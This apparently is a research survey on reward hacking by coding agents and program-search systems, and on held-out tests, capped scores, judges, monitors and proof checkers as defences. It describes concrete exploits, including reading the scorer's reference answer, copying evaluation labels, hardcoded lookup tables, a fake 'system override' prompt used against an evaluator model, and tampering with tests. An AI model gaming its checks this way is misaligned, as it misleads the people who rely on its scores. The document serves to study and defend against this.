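A developer doesn't have to choose between showing an agent every test and showing it none. The agent can work with full feedback from some tests while the developer keeps others back to check the finished work, much as Kaggle keeps a private score. The developer can then calculate

gap = visible score − held-out score

If a program passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones, the gap is 35 percentage points, and the visible score overstates how good the program is. Several studies treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking. The measure is valid only if honest work would score about the same on both sets, which is hard to ensure.

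This design leaves the agent under the same pressure to raise the visible score. It is meant to show the developer the effects of that pressure.

### METR's comparison of two benchmarks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, gave early evidence that a visible scorer encourages cheating. METR tested OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. The model reward hacked in 0.7% of the HCAST runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where o3 could see the entire scoring function. That implies a rate of about 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 hacked in every run.

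In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its code instead searched the running Python program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronization that the scorer needed to time the code. Knowing how the scorer works makes such an exploit much easier to write. But the exploit works only if the agent's code can reach the reference answer, so running that code separately from the scorer would block it even if the agent could read the scorer.

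METR suggested that seeing the scoring function made it easier for the model to bypass and made the model more likely to consider doing so. It also offered two other explanations. RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and the two benchmarks used different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, provides some evidence against the scaffolding explanation. Replacing the developer's own scaffold with an open-source one changed the hacking rate from 51% to 58% for GPT-5.4 and from 71% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

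The benchmarks also score tasks differently. HCAST scores are capped at 1, and many are pass/fail, so an agent that has solved the task gains nothing more by cheating. METR also looked for cheating differently, starting from unusually high scores on RE-Bench and from another model's reports on HCAST. The factor of 43 therefore can't be attributed to showing o3 the scorer alone, although that may well explain a large part of it.

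### Users who keep asking for a higher score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of using coding agents, where the user watches a reported score and doesn't read the code. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote scripts to predict a yes/no label in census data. The models had the correct labels for 600 training examples and 200 public evaluation examples, while the researchers kept another 200 examples private. After each round, a simulated user reported the public accuracy and asked the model to improve it.

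All ten runs exploited the public labels within ten rounds. On average, GPT-5.4 first did so in round 1.4 and Opus 4.6 in round 3.6. Public accuracy reached 100% in every run, while private accuracy averaged about 81%.

One of GPT-5.4's scripts shows why the private score held up. The script trained an ordinary model, then copied the labels from the evaluation file if it contained any and used the model's predictions if it didn't. The cheating made the public score meaningless but didn't damage the model. In a later task on recognizing historical Japanese characters, Opus 4.6 turned the public labels directly into its submission and scored 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private. The gap between the public and private scores thus depends on what the agent built besides the shortcut.

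The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks based on Kaggle contests: 10 with tables, 12 with text and 12 with images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. GPT-5.4 also judged the runs, reading the code for signs of exploitation, such as copying the public labels or training on them. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of a sample, and most of its errors were missed exploits.

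The judge found exploitation in 403 runs, or 30%, with at least one case on every task. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B exploited at least once. The rate was 61% for the GPT models and 27% for the Claude models, which means that about 15 of the 408 runs by Llama models and DeepSeek R1 involved exploitation. GPT models mostly copied labels into their predictions, while Claude models more often trained on them.

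More capable agents exploited the public score more often. Chen and colleagues measured capability by private score, and its rank correlation with exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The 13 agents came from only four families, so some of this correlation may reflect how particular companies train their models. Cheating also affected the private scores, because a run ended once the public score was perfect, and an agent that copied the labels early had little time to improve its model.

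The researchers then varied the user's tone, using four agents on three tasks, so each row of the table covers only 12 runs.

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 | 19.7 |
| Firm | 7 | 8.2 |
| Insistent (the default) | 9 | 4.1 |
| Abusive | 5 | 12.2 |

Agents under more pressure exploited the visible score earlier, except when the user swore at them. That exception reflects a difference of four runs and may be due to chance.

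The wording of the rules mattered more. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the labels at some point. When the prompt told agents to treat the public examples as a held-out test, 9 still did. In one of these runs, Opus 4.6 decided that it shouldn't train on the labels and then copied them into its submission. When the prompt explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or prediction, only one run exploited them.

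Instructions had worked much less well for METR. On one RE-Bench task, o3 still planned to hack in most of its 20 runs when told to solve the task as intended or not to cheat. Those instructions were general, whereas the successful ban and the sentence that worked best in Ghosh's coding tests both named the forbidden acts. The successful ban was also tested on newer models. Some agents may not regard a shortcut as cheating until someone says so. In 43% of the runs that *BAITBENCH* classified as hacking, the agent described the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. But ignorance can't explain o3's behavior. After it had planned one hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

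The prompts in AgentPressureBench also told agents that a hidden evaluator would score private data, but this was evidently not enough to stop them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, one paragraph about a held-out set got an agent to stop memorizing the rows that determined its score. The results may differ because the agents understood their goals differently. Chen and colleagues' simulated user demanded a higher public score in every round and never mentioned the private score again.

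### Held-out tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the split to much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets.

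Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. One database passed all the visible tests and only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping couldn't find columns that a join had added. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000.

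The most blatant exploit came from OpenAI's Codex agent, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answer for each test. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search software around the agent discarded it because the table had a higher visible score. Withholding the visible tests from the agent would have prevented the table, but selecting candidates by their held-out scores would also have kept the real compiler.

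Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together, and Zhao and colleagues say the database failure was not deliberate. They still call the whole gap reward hacking, and they conclude that more capable models do less of it because those models had smaller gaps. But even Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points in a comparison of search methods.

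SpecBench's own check on another compiler suggests that the gap between visible and held-out scores is a poor measure of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had written this compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nobody had used the visible tests to develop it, so the 14.5-point gap can't have come from gaming them. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, a requirement that its original test suite never checked.

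Showing agents some combined tests had mixed effects. On the database task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the held-back tests had contained information the agents could use. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the information, and may backfire when the combinations are too hard for it.

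More search widened the gap in an earlier study of 43 graphics-processor routines, which the same paper includes. The visible score measured a routine's speed in isolation, and the held-out score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the shares of tasks that improved on each score grew from 26 percentage points after ten steps to 58 after a hundred. The researchers counted every visible gain without a held-out gain as reward hacking. This probably overstates the problem, since a routine that really is faster may take up too little of the training time for the gain to be measurable.

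### Work that the tests do not cover

Held-out tests of the same kind as the visible ones can miss a whole category of failure. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a web table as a library of reusable components. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behavior in a demonstration page. In some runs the agents could query the suite and see each test's name and result, but never its code.

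The six runs without the suite passed between 148 and 189 tests. Eleven of the twelve runs with access used the suite, and those eleven passed 221 or 222. Withholding the suite therefore caused a large loss of ability, with runs missing between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviors.

Ma and colleagues also examined the code the agents delivered. The six runs without the suite produced real but incomplete libraries and no demonstration page, so the researchers built pages around them to run the tests. In seven of the twelve runs with access to the suite, the agent put at least one of four main functions directly into the page, leaving that part of the library unused or missing. In one case, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

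The agents passed an accurate set of tests and still failed to deliver what the user had asked for. More held-out tests of the page's behavior would have missed this, because the page worked. The experiment covers only one task, but it gives unusually direct evidence that withholding a verifier can change how an agent works. Without the tests, both agents concentrated on the library. When the prompt described the tests as an aid and not the goal, Claude built a proper library in all three runs, while GPT-5.5 did so only in the one run where it never used the tests.

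### Held-out tests compared with a judge

If held-out tests also catch honest mistakes, reading the code might be a better way to find cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared the two methods on 154 hard programming puzzles. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI could read, edit and run the visible tests. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases for each puzzle, up to ten, without telling the agents.

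Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, such as hardcoded answers, and three were heuristics that worked for the visible cases but didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The held-out tests also missed some faulty solutions. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed every test, visible and held-out. A program that handles only 95% of possible inputs has about a 60% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests. Some other Claude solutions hardcoded a few answers and still failed visible tests, so comparing the two scores wouldn't have flagged them.

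A GPT-5 judge that read the problem and the final code did better. On the 145 puzzles with unambiguous tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to such a judge. But the evidence is thin, because the judges were compared on only 12 confirmed cases. People reviewed mainly the solutions that one of the automated methods had flagged, so a cheat that all of them missed could have gone unnoticed.

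Short puzzle solutions are also easier to judge than the large codebases where Zhong and colleagues' reviewers missed much of the cheating. A held-out test costs less to run than a judge, and comments in the code can't change the test's result.

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict on whether newer or more capable agents exploit more, and on how useful held-out tests are. More capable agents exploited more in AgentPressureBench but had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*. *EvilGenie* found no clear trend over time and a decline among newer Claude reasoning models. Held-out tests revealed large problems in *SpecBench* but were of little use in *EvilGenie*.

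The studies disagree about ability mostly because they count different things. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary errors have the same effect. Suppose two models pass all the visible tests, but the weaker one fails 40% of the held-out tests through honest mistakes, while the stronger one fails 10% only because it memorized answers. The gap between visible and held-out scores is four times as large for the weaker model, although only the stronger one cheated.

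*SpecBench* mostly measures whether agents can build a large program that works as a whole, and stronger models are better at this. AgentPressureBench counts how often agents used labels from a file they could read. Every agent could in principle have used them, so the results depend more on whether an agent thought of doing so and was willing to. Greater ability can therefore narrow the gap between visible and withheld scores on *SpecBench* while increasing cheating on AgentPressureBench.

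The disagreement about held-out tests has more to do with how researchers chose them. *EvilGenie* drew them at random from the same pool as the visible tests, so a heuristic that works on that pool passes both. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports the same problem with agents that relied on the most frequent answer in a mathematics dataset, a shortcut that also worked on the held-out questions. *SpecBench* wrote harder held-out tests, which catch more faults but make it impossible to attribute the gap between visible and held-out scores to cheating. A developer who wants to know whether the product works should choose harder tests. To learn whether the agent cheated, the developer also needs a person or an AI judge to read the code behind any large gap.

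### A score that honest work cannot exceed

*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* instead makes cheating detectable from the visible score. Its method, CapCode, builds coding tasks with randomized tests so that the best honest score is below 100%. A score well above this cap is evidence of cheating.

Suppose that 20 of 100 tests each require one of two answers, chosen by a coin flip whose result isn't in the task description. A perfect honest program passes the other 80 tests and, on average, half of these 20, for an average score of 90. Its chance of passing all 100 is about one in a million. An agent that copies the expected answers will pass all 100, which reveals the copying. The tests with contradictory requirements in *ImpossibleBench* work the same way, except that the highest score an honest program can get on them is zero.

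A cap avoids the main weakness of the gap, because honest mistakes only lower the score. But it catches only agents whose cheating takes their score above it. In the illustration, an agent whose honest score is 50 could copy answers until it reached 85, and held-out tests would still be needed to expose it. An agent that recognized the design could also stop at 90 on purpose. In experiments on several datasets, CapCode detected cheating and preserved the models' performance ranking. A related training method, CapReward, reduced cheating by discouraging scores above the cap.

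### Keeping the held-out result out of the loop

An agent with a visible scorer keeps most of the feedback it needs, and a held-out scorer gives the developer a separate measurement. This works only if the developer runs the held-out scorer instead of relying on the agent's report. In one task from *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent builds the evaluation of a model, and the visible scorer accepts whatever result that evaluation produces. If the agent leaks the answers or grades loosely, its evaluation can give the model a score of nearly 1.0, while an independent evaluation gives it about 0.5.

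*AIRA_2* (2026), a system of agents that do machine-learning research, scores its candidates on three separate sets of data. Agents receive the scores on the first set but never see its labels, which rules out the copying that was common in AgentPressureBench. The system uses the second set only to choose the final result after the search has ended. The third is a test set, and neither the agents nor the software that directs them receives its scores.

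The separate set for choosing the winner matters because a held-out score becomes another target once it is used to make a decision. If the software returns the score to the agent, repeated queries can reveal the labels, as on a contest leaderboard. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and saw which scored higher. With exact scores and 1,000 yes/no examples, an agent that changes one answer at a time can recover every label in about 1,000 queries.

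If a developer discards each program that fails the held-out tests and runs the agent again, a faulty program will probably pass after enough tries, even if the agent never sees the score. The same can happen when an agent can query a judge repeatedly. Rerunning the agent this way is best-of-N selection against the held-out scorer, so the developer needs fresh tests to find out how good the surviving program is.

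## Program search that depends on its evaluator

Some systems stop working if developers withhold the scorer. In program search, a language model writes many versions of a program, an evaluator (the field's term for a scorer) runs and scores each one, and the software builds the next versions from the best so far. The method has found new mathematics and sped up software in daily use, which makes it the strongest case for leaving a scorer in place. It also applies far more optimization pressure than picking the best of sixteen answers, so the search is likely to find any flaw in the evaluator.

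### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a program-search system from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more numbers to maximize.
2. The software picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
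3. A language model proposes changes to the program.
4. The software applies the changes and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. It adds the new program and its scores to the database and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary way takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that, like Strassen's, also speed up larger matrices when applied block by block. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half numbers, so it could check the method exactly.

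AlphaEvolve also improved the formula that Google's data centers use to rank the machines available for each new job. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the new formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google adopted it in all its data centers. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit unused on machines that have run out of memory or processing power.

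The researchers also tested a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of the best programs so far, to measure the value of feedback. It did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem. Even this version had an evaluator to score the model's programs. Without one, the software could not select which programs to build on or which to return at the end, and the user would get thousands of unranked programs. AlphaEvolve's method therefore cannot work without an evaluator, whereas a coding agent can still write a decent program without tests.

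*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested the loop on 67 mathematics problems. The loop slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). For most of these problems, the programs in the database were themselves search routines. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, so one call to the language model could lead to a search through millions of candidates.

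Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that customers run the evaluator themselves and send back the scores. AlphaEvolve therefore needs to be able to query the evaluator but doesn't need its code. The payments company Klarna reports that a three-week search tried nearly 6,000 programs and doubled the speed of a training pipeline. Google selected this testimonial, but it describes commercial use rather than a benchmark.

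### Sampling until a checker accepts

A simpler method uses no feedback between attempts. A model answers the same question repeatedly until a checker accepts an answer. Suppose that 2% of the model's answers are right. The chance that 100 answers include at least one right one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A perfect checker will find that answer, so access to it raises the success rate from 2% to 87%.

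Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If 200 out of 10,000 answers are right, it accepts those 200 and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so the first answer it accepts is right only about 67% of the time (200 out of 298). Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the checker accepts something, but doesn't change this percentage.

The same checker's acceptances are much less reliable on harder questions. If 20% of the model's answers are right, an accepted answer is right 96% of the time, but if only 0.2% are right, an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. For accepted answers to be right 99% of the time, the checker could accept at most about one wrong answer in 4,900 when 2% of answers are right, and one in 49,000 when 0.2% are. A checker that is good enough for today's tasks may be inadequate for harder ones, even if nothing is trying to fool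 it.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed the difference that a checker makes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per bug. With 250 attempts per bug, it produced at least one fix that passed the project's tests for 56% of them. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt per bug.

The researchers had no automatic checker to choose the final answer for a set of mathematics problems. A small Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 samples, and to 98.44% in 10,000. But majority voting and reward models often failed to select a right answer when the samples contained one. The largest improvement with these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of the problems.

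The same tests selected and graded the fixes behind the SWE-bench Lite figure, so any wrong fix that passed counted as a success. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) avoided this problem by sampling short Python programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, then grading it on a much larger set of hidden tests.

Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. Some models' passing programs were right less often than a stronger model's first attempt. These models could never catch up by sampling more because, as the arithmetic above shows, extra samples can't raise the proportion of accepted answers that are right.

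Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts to make when a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for returning a correct program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, an accepted program is worth returning only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. For the four models they tested, the best number of attempts at this penalty was five or fewer, even if computation was free, and at a high enough penalty it is zero. The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where more of the accepted programs are wrong.

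The models in both studies are old, but the limit still applies. Better models answer a given question correctly more often, but users then give them harder questions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that checking an agent's behavior is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's ability.

### How searches exploited their evaluators

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the total area under the function. The evaluator estimated these quantities numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method to get an impossibly high score. For example, a program that estimates an area from a thousand sample points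 would miss any spike that lies between two of them.

Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width. The area under such a function is the sum of the areas of its steps, so the evaluator can calculate it without estimation error. This restriction had worked on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds. The exploit was also easy to notice, because mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. This limit serves the same purpose as the cap on honest scores in CapCode.

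Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, described another flaw in a blog post on *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners, but the evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. If it ignores differences below a billionth, for example, a polygon with several corners within a billionth of each other can pass, because those corners are almost the same distance from any other corner.

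An evaluator can safely tolerate small errors if a proof shows that they still imply an exact solution. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to arrange spheres around a central one without overlap, the evaluator added up all the overlaps. Georgiev and colleagues found that a total below about 10⁻²⁰ guaranteed that an arrangement with no overlap existed. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fit 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

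Language models inside an evaluator can be harder to secure. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by asking questions of a cheap language model that knew the answer. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but it did so when questions were phrased in certain ways, and the best programs came to specialize in extracting the answer quickly. The researchers then restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, and programs that asked questions still did better than ones that could not. They were less reliable than the researchers had hoped, partly because the model often answered wrongly.

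In another experiment, the evaluator's mistakes made an honest solution score badly. The programs had to find a prize of $110 behind one of three doors by asking two yes/no questions of guards, some of whom might lie. Cheap language models played the guards. The search soon found a strategy that would win every time if the guards followed their rules, but it earned only $83 on average because the models answered some of its complicated questions incorrectly. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs tried to manipulate the models instead, and one earned the full $110 with a fake "system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth.

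More reliable guards would have removed the reason for this trick. A scorer that rejects right answers can therefore encourage exploits, as can one that accepts wrong answers. This also happened with GPT-5 in the coding loop that returned a failure for every honest solution.

An evaluator can also leave part of a task unscored. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile a square grid of any size, subject to certain rules, but scored the programs only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. The resulting programs were optimal for those sizes and inconsistent for others.

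Withholding some information did help, though, when the aim was a general method. For several problems, the researchers scored programs on a wide range of sizes but included earlier solutions in the prompt only for small sizes. The search had fewer examples to imitate but kept its score, and they found that its programs generalized better than when the prompt contained more data.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

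An exploit is much harder to notice when nobody knows how high a legitimate score can be. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster routines for graphics processors. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

Outside analysts could not reproduce the claimed speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the routines and found that the system had bypassed the correctness check. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the evaluator therefore measured the speed of routines without testing whether they worked.

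The optimization tasks in *Multi-step SWE* show how to design a more secure evaluator for speed. The reward is

r = c × v

Here c is 1 if the program's outputs are correct and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the program is faster than a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. A fast but wrong program gets no reward, and appearing a hundred times faster than the threshold adds no reward. The formula alone would not have protected Sakana, because an exploit that bypasses the correctness check can make c equal to 1. *Multi-step SWE* therefore also runs its verifier in a separate container, on a copy of the agent's files.

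Developers can also limit the damage from a flawed evaluator. Google's scheduler uses AlphaEvolve's formula only to rank machines it has already found suitable for a job. A bad formula would waste capacity but could not assign a job to a machine that couldn't run it. In another project, AlphaEvolve made part of the software that runs language models 32% faster. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

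This kind of hardening adds to the work of leaving the scorer in place. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours, on average, to prepare a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that these experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker is about as secure as a scorer can be. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless that program has a bug, it accepts no invalid proofs, so the first accepted proof is valid however many attempts it took. The checker may fail to finish on some valid proofs, but Stroebl and colleagues consider this a smaller problem, because the model can generate more proofs.

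Optimization pressure then doesn't make the proof invalid, but the proof can still be of the wrong theorem. Suppose a programmer wants a sorting routine and specifies only that its output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a computer can prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, while formal verification covers all of them. But formal verification guarantees only what the specification requires.

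In mathematics, a formal statement may accidentally include an impossible assumption, from which any conclusion follows. More search makes such a mistake more likely to matter, because the search may find an easy proof of the faulty statement long before it could prove the intended one. The best protection is for people to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The search must also be unable to change the statement or add assumptions.

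Proof checkers also cover only part of mathematics in practice. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a geometry with finitely many points. In three dimensions, one AI system proved the size of a set AlphaEvolve had found, and another, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Provers have improved greatly since then, but many goals outside mathematics still have no precise statement to prove.

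### When checking falls behind generation

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues that coding agents have made checking a solution harder than finding one, contrary to the old assumption. Agents can now easily produce complicated programs, but it is difficult to tell whether a program does what the user wanted. Users often can't state everything they want until they see something wrong, so any scorer measures only part of it. Training against it teaches a model to exploit the difference between what the scorer measures and what the user wants.

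The Qwen Team judges scorers by whether they can be used at scale, how much of the user's intention they capture, and whether they withstand optimization. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they capture little of the intention. Language-model judges capture more but are easier to exploit. Expert reviewers capture the intention well and are hard to exploit, but they are too expensive to use at scale. The team concludes that no fixed scorer can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their scorers.

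Its main experiment trained a Qwen model to fix bugs in real projects. The researchers had already removed later versions of the code from each project's history and turned off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Under these restrictions, attempts that tampered with the tests' expected answers passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% overall, perhaps partly because agents tamper when they are already struggling. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, but made up only 4% of all attempts.

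Better tests can't catch this second kind of shortcut, because a copied fix is usually correct code. The researchers therefore added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network use and file changes, and lowered the reward if it found a known shortcut. An AI reviewer regularly looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench, in percent of attempts.

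| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed in total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The monitored model passed fewer tests but fixed far more bugs legitimately. A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the worse model. However, the monitor used in training also decided which passes were legitimate, so it would have counted any shortcut missing from its list as a legitimate fix. An independent review of the passing attempts would provide stronger evidence.

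The team also made a scorer harder to game by changing what it measured. The original judge scored web pages from their source code and screenshots. It rewarded longer code, so models learned to pad their pages. The replacement used a browser to click, scroll and fill in forms, then scored how the page behaved. Code length stayed stable under this judge, and the trained model did better on test tasks.

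These experiments support continual repair, but they don't show that every scorer must eventually fail. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. Some individual programs can still be proved correct. A better search also doesn't weaken the check on AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, because the method either multiplies matrices correctly or it doesn't. The paper's argument applies mainly to tasks where people can't say exactly what they want.

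For those tasks, hardening a scorer once is not enough. Hiding it would not fix its flaws and would lose the gains from search, much as hiding tests makes coding agents somewhat less capable. A developer who keeps the scorer available should have people inspect a sample of the outputs it accepts, and repeat this whenever the model or the difficulty of the tasks changes. A false-acceptance rate of 1% is measured on one model's wrong answers to one set of questions, and a new model may give different wrong answers that the scorer accepts far more often.

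## Systems that write their own tests and check their own work

AlphaEvolve can't work without an evaluator, but many systems that lose access to a scorer can build a substitute. A coding agent can write tests from the task description. A model can grade its own answer against a rubric, or answer a question many times and pick the most common answer. These substitutes restore some of the lost ability and some of the optimization pressure, although the system now optimizes for its own estimate of the score.

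### Tests written from the task description

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, showed that a model's own tests can help choose among its own programs. Their method has five steps:

1. The model reads a programming problem, without any example tests, and writes 100 solutions.
2. The same model reads the problem again and writes up to 500 tests, each with an input and an expected output.
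3. The software runs every solution on every test.
4. It groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It multiplies the number of solutions in each group by the number of tests they pass, and returns a solution from the group with the highest product.

The method assumes that wrong solutions rarely agree with each other. In one problem, a function had to report whether every number in a list was below a threshold. A group of 61 correct solutions passed 218 of the model's tests, and multiplying the two numbers gives a score of 13,298. Another group of 30 solutions mishandled numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests, for a score of 6,780. This incorrect group would have ranked first if the method had counted only the tests passed.

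The table shows the percentage of problems that a 2022 OpenAI model solved. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of the model's solutions was right, so it shows the percentage a perfect scorer could reach by choosing among them. The model wrote 100 solutions per problem for HumanEval, 50 for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContests.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen with its own tests | Perfect choice |
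|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 47.0 | 65.8 | 92.1 |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2 | 34.6 | 59.4 |
| APPS, competition level | 1.8 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| CodeContests | 0.7 | 2.1 | 13.9 |

Self-written tests recovered about 40% of the possible gain on short functions, but only 4% and 11% on the two sets of competition problems. Models often can't write good tests for problems they can't solve.

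Some of the failures came from tests that repeated the program's mistake. One problem asked for a list to be sorted in ascending or descending order, depending on the sum of its first and last values. Four solutions added up all the values instead and passed 138 of the model's tests. They ranked above three correct solutions that passed 158, because the score multiplied the number of solutions by the number of tests passed (4 × 138 is larger than 3 × 158). Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a test "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but one of the model's solutions passes. Hidden tests written by someone who understood the problem would have rejected the four solutions.

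More recent software agents seem to gain less from writing tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 runs by six models from 2025 on 500 real bug reports. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the bugs and fixed 71.8% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for 97.6% and fixed 63.4%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new tests.

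| Model | New instruction | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 |

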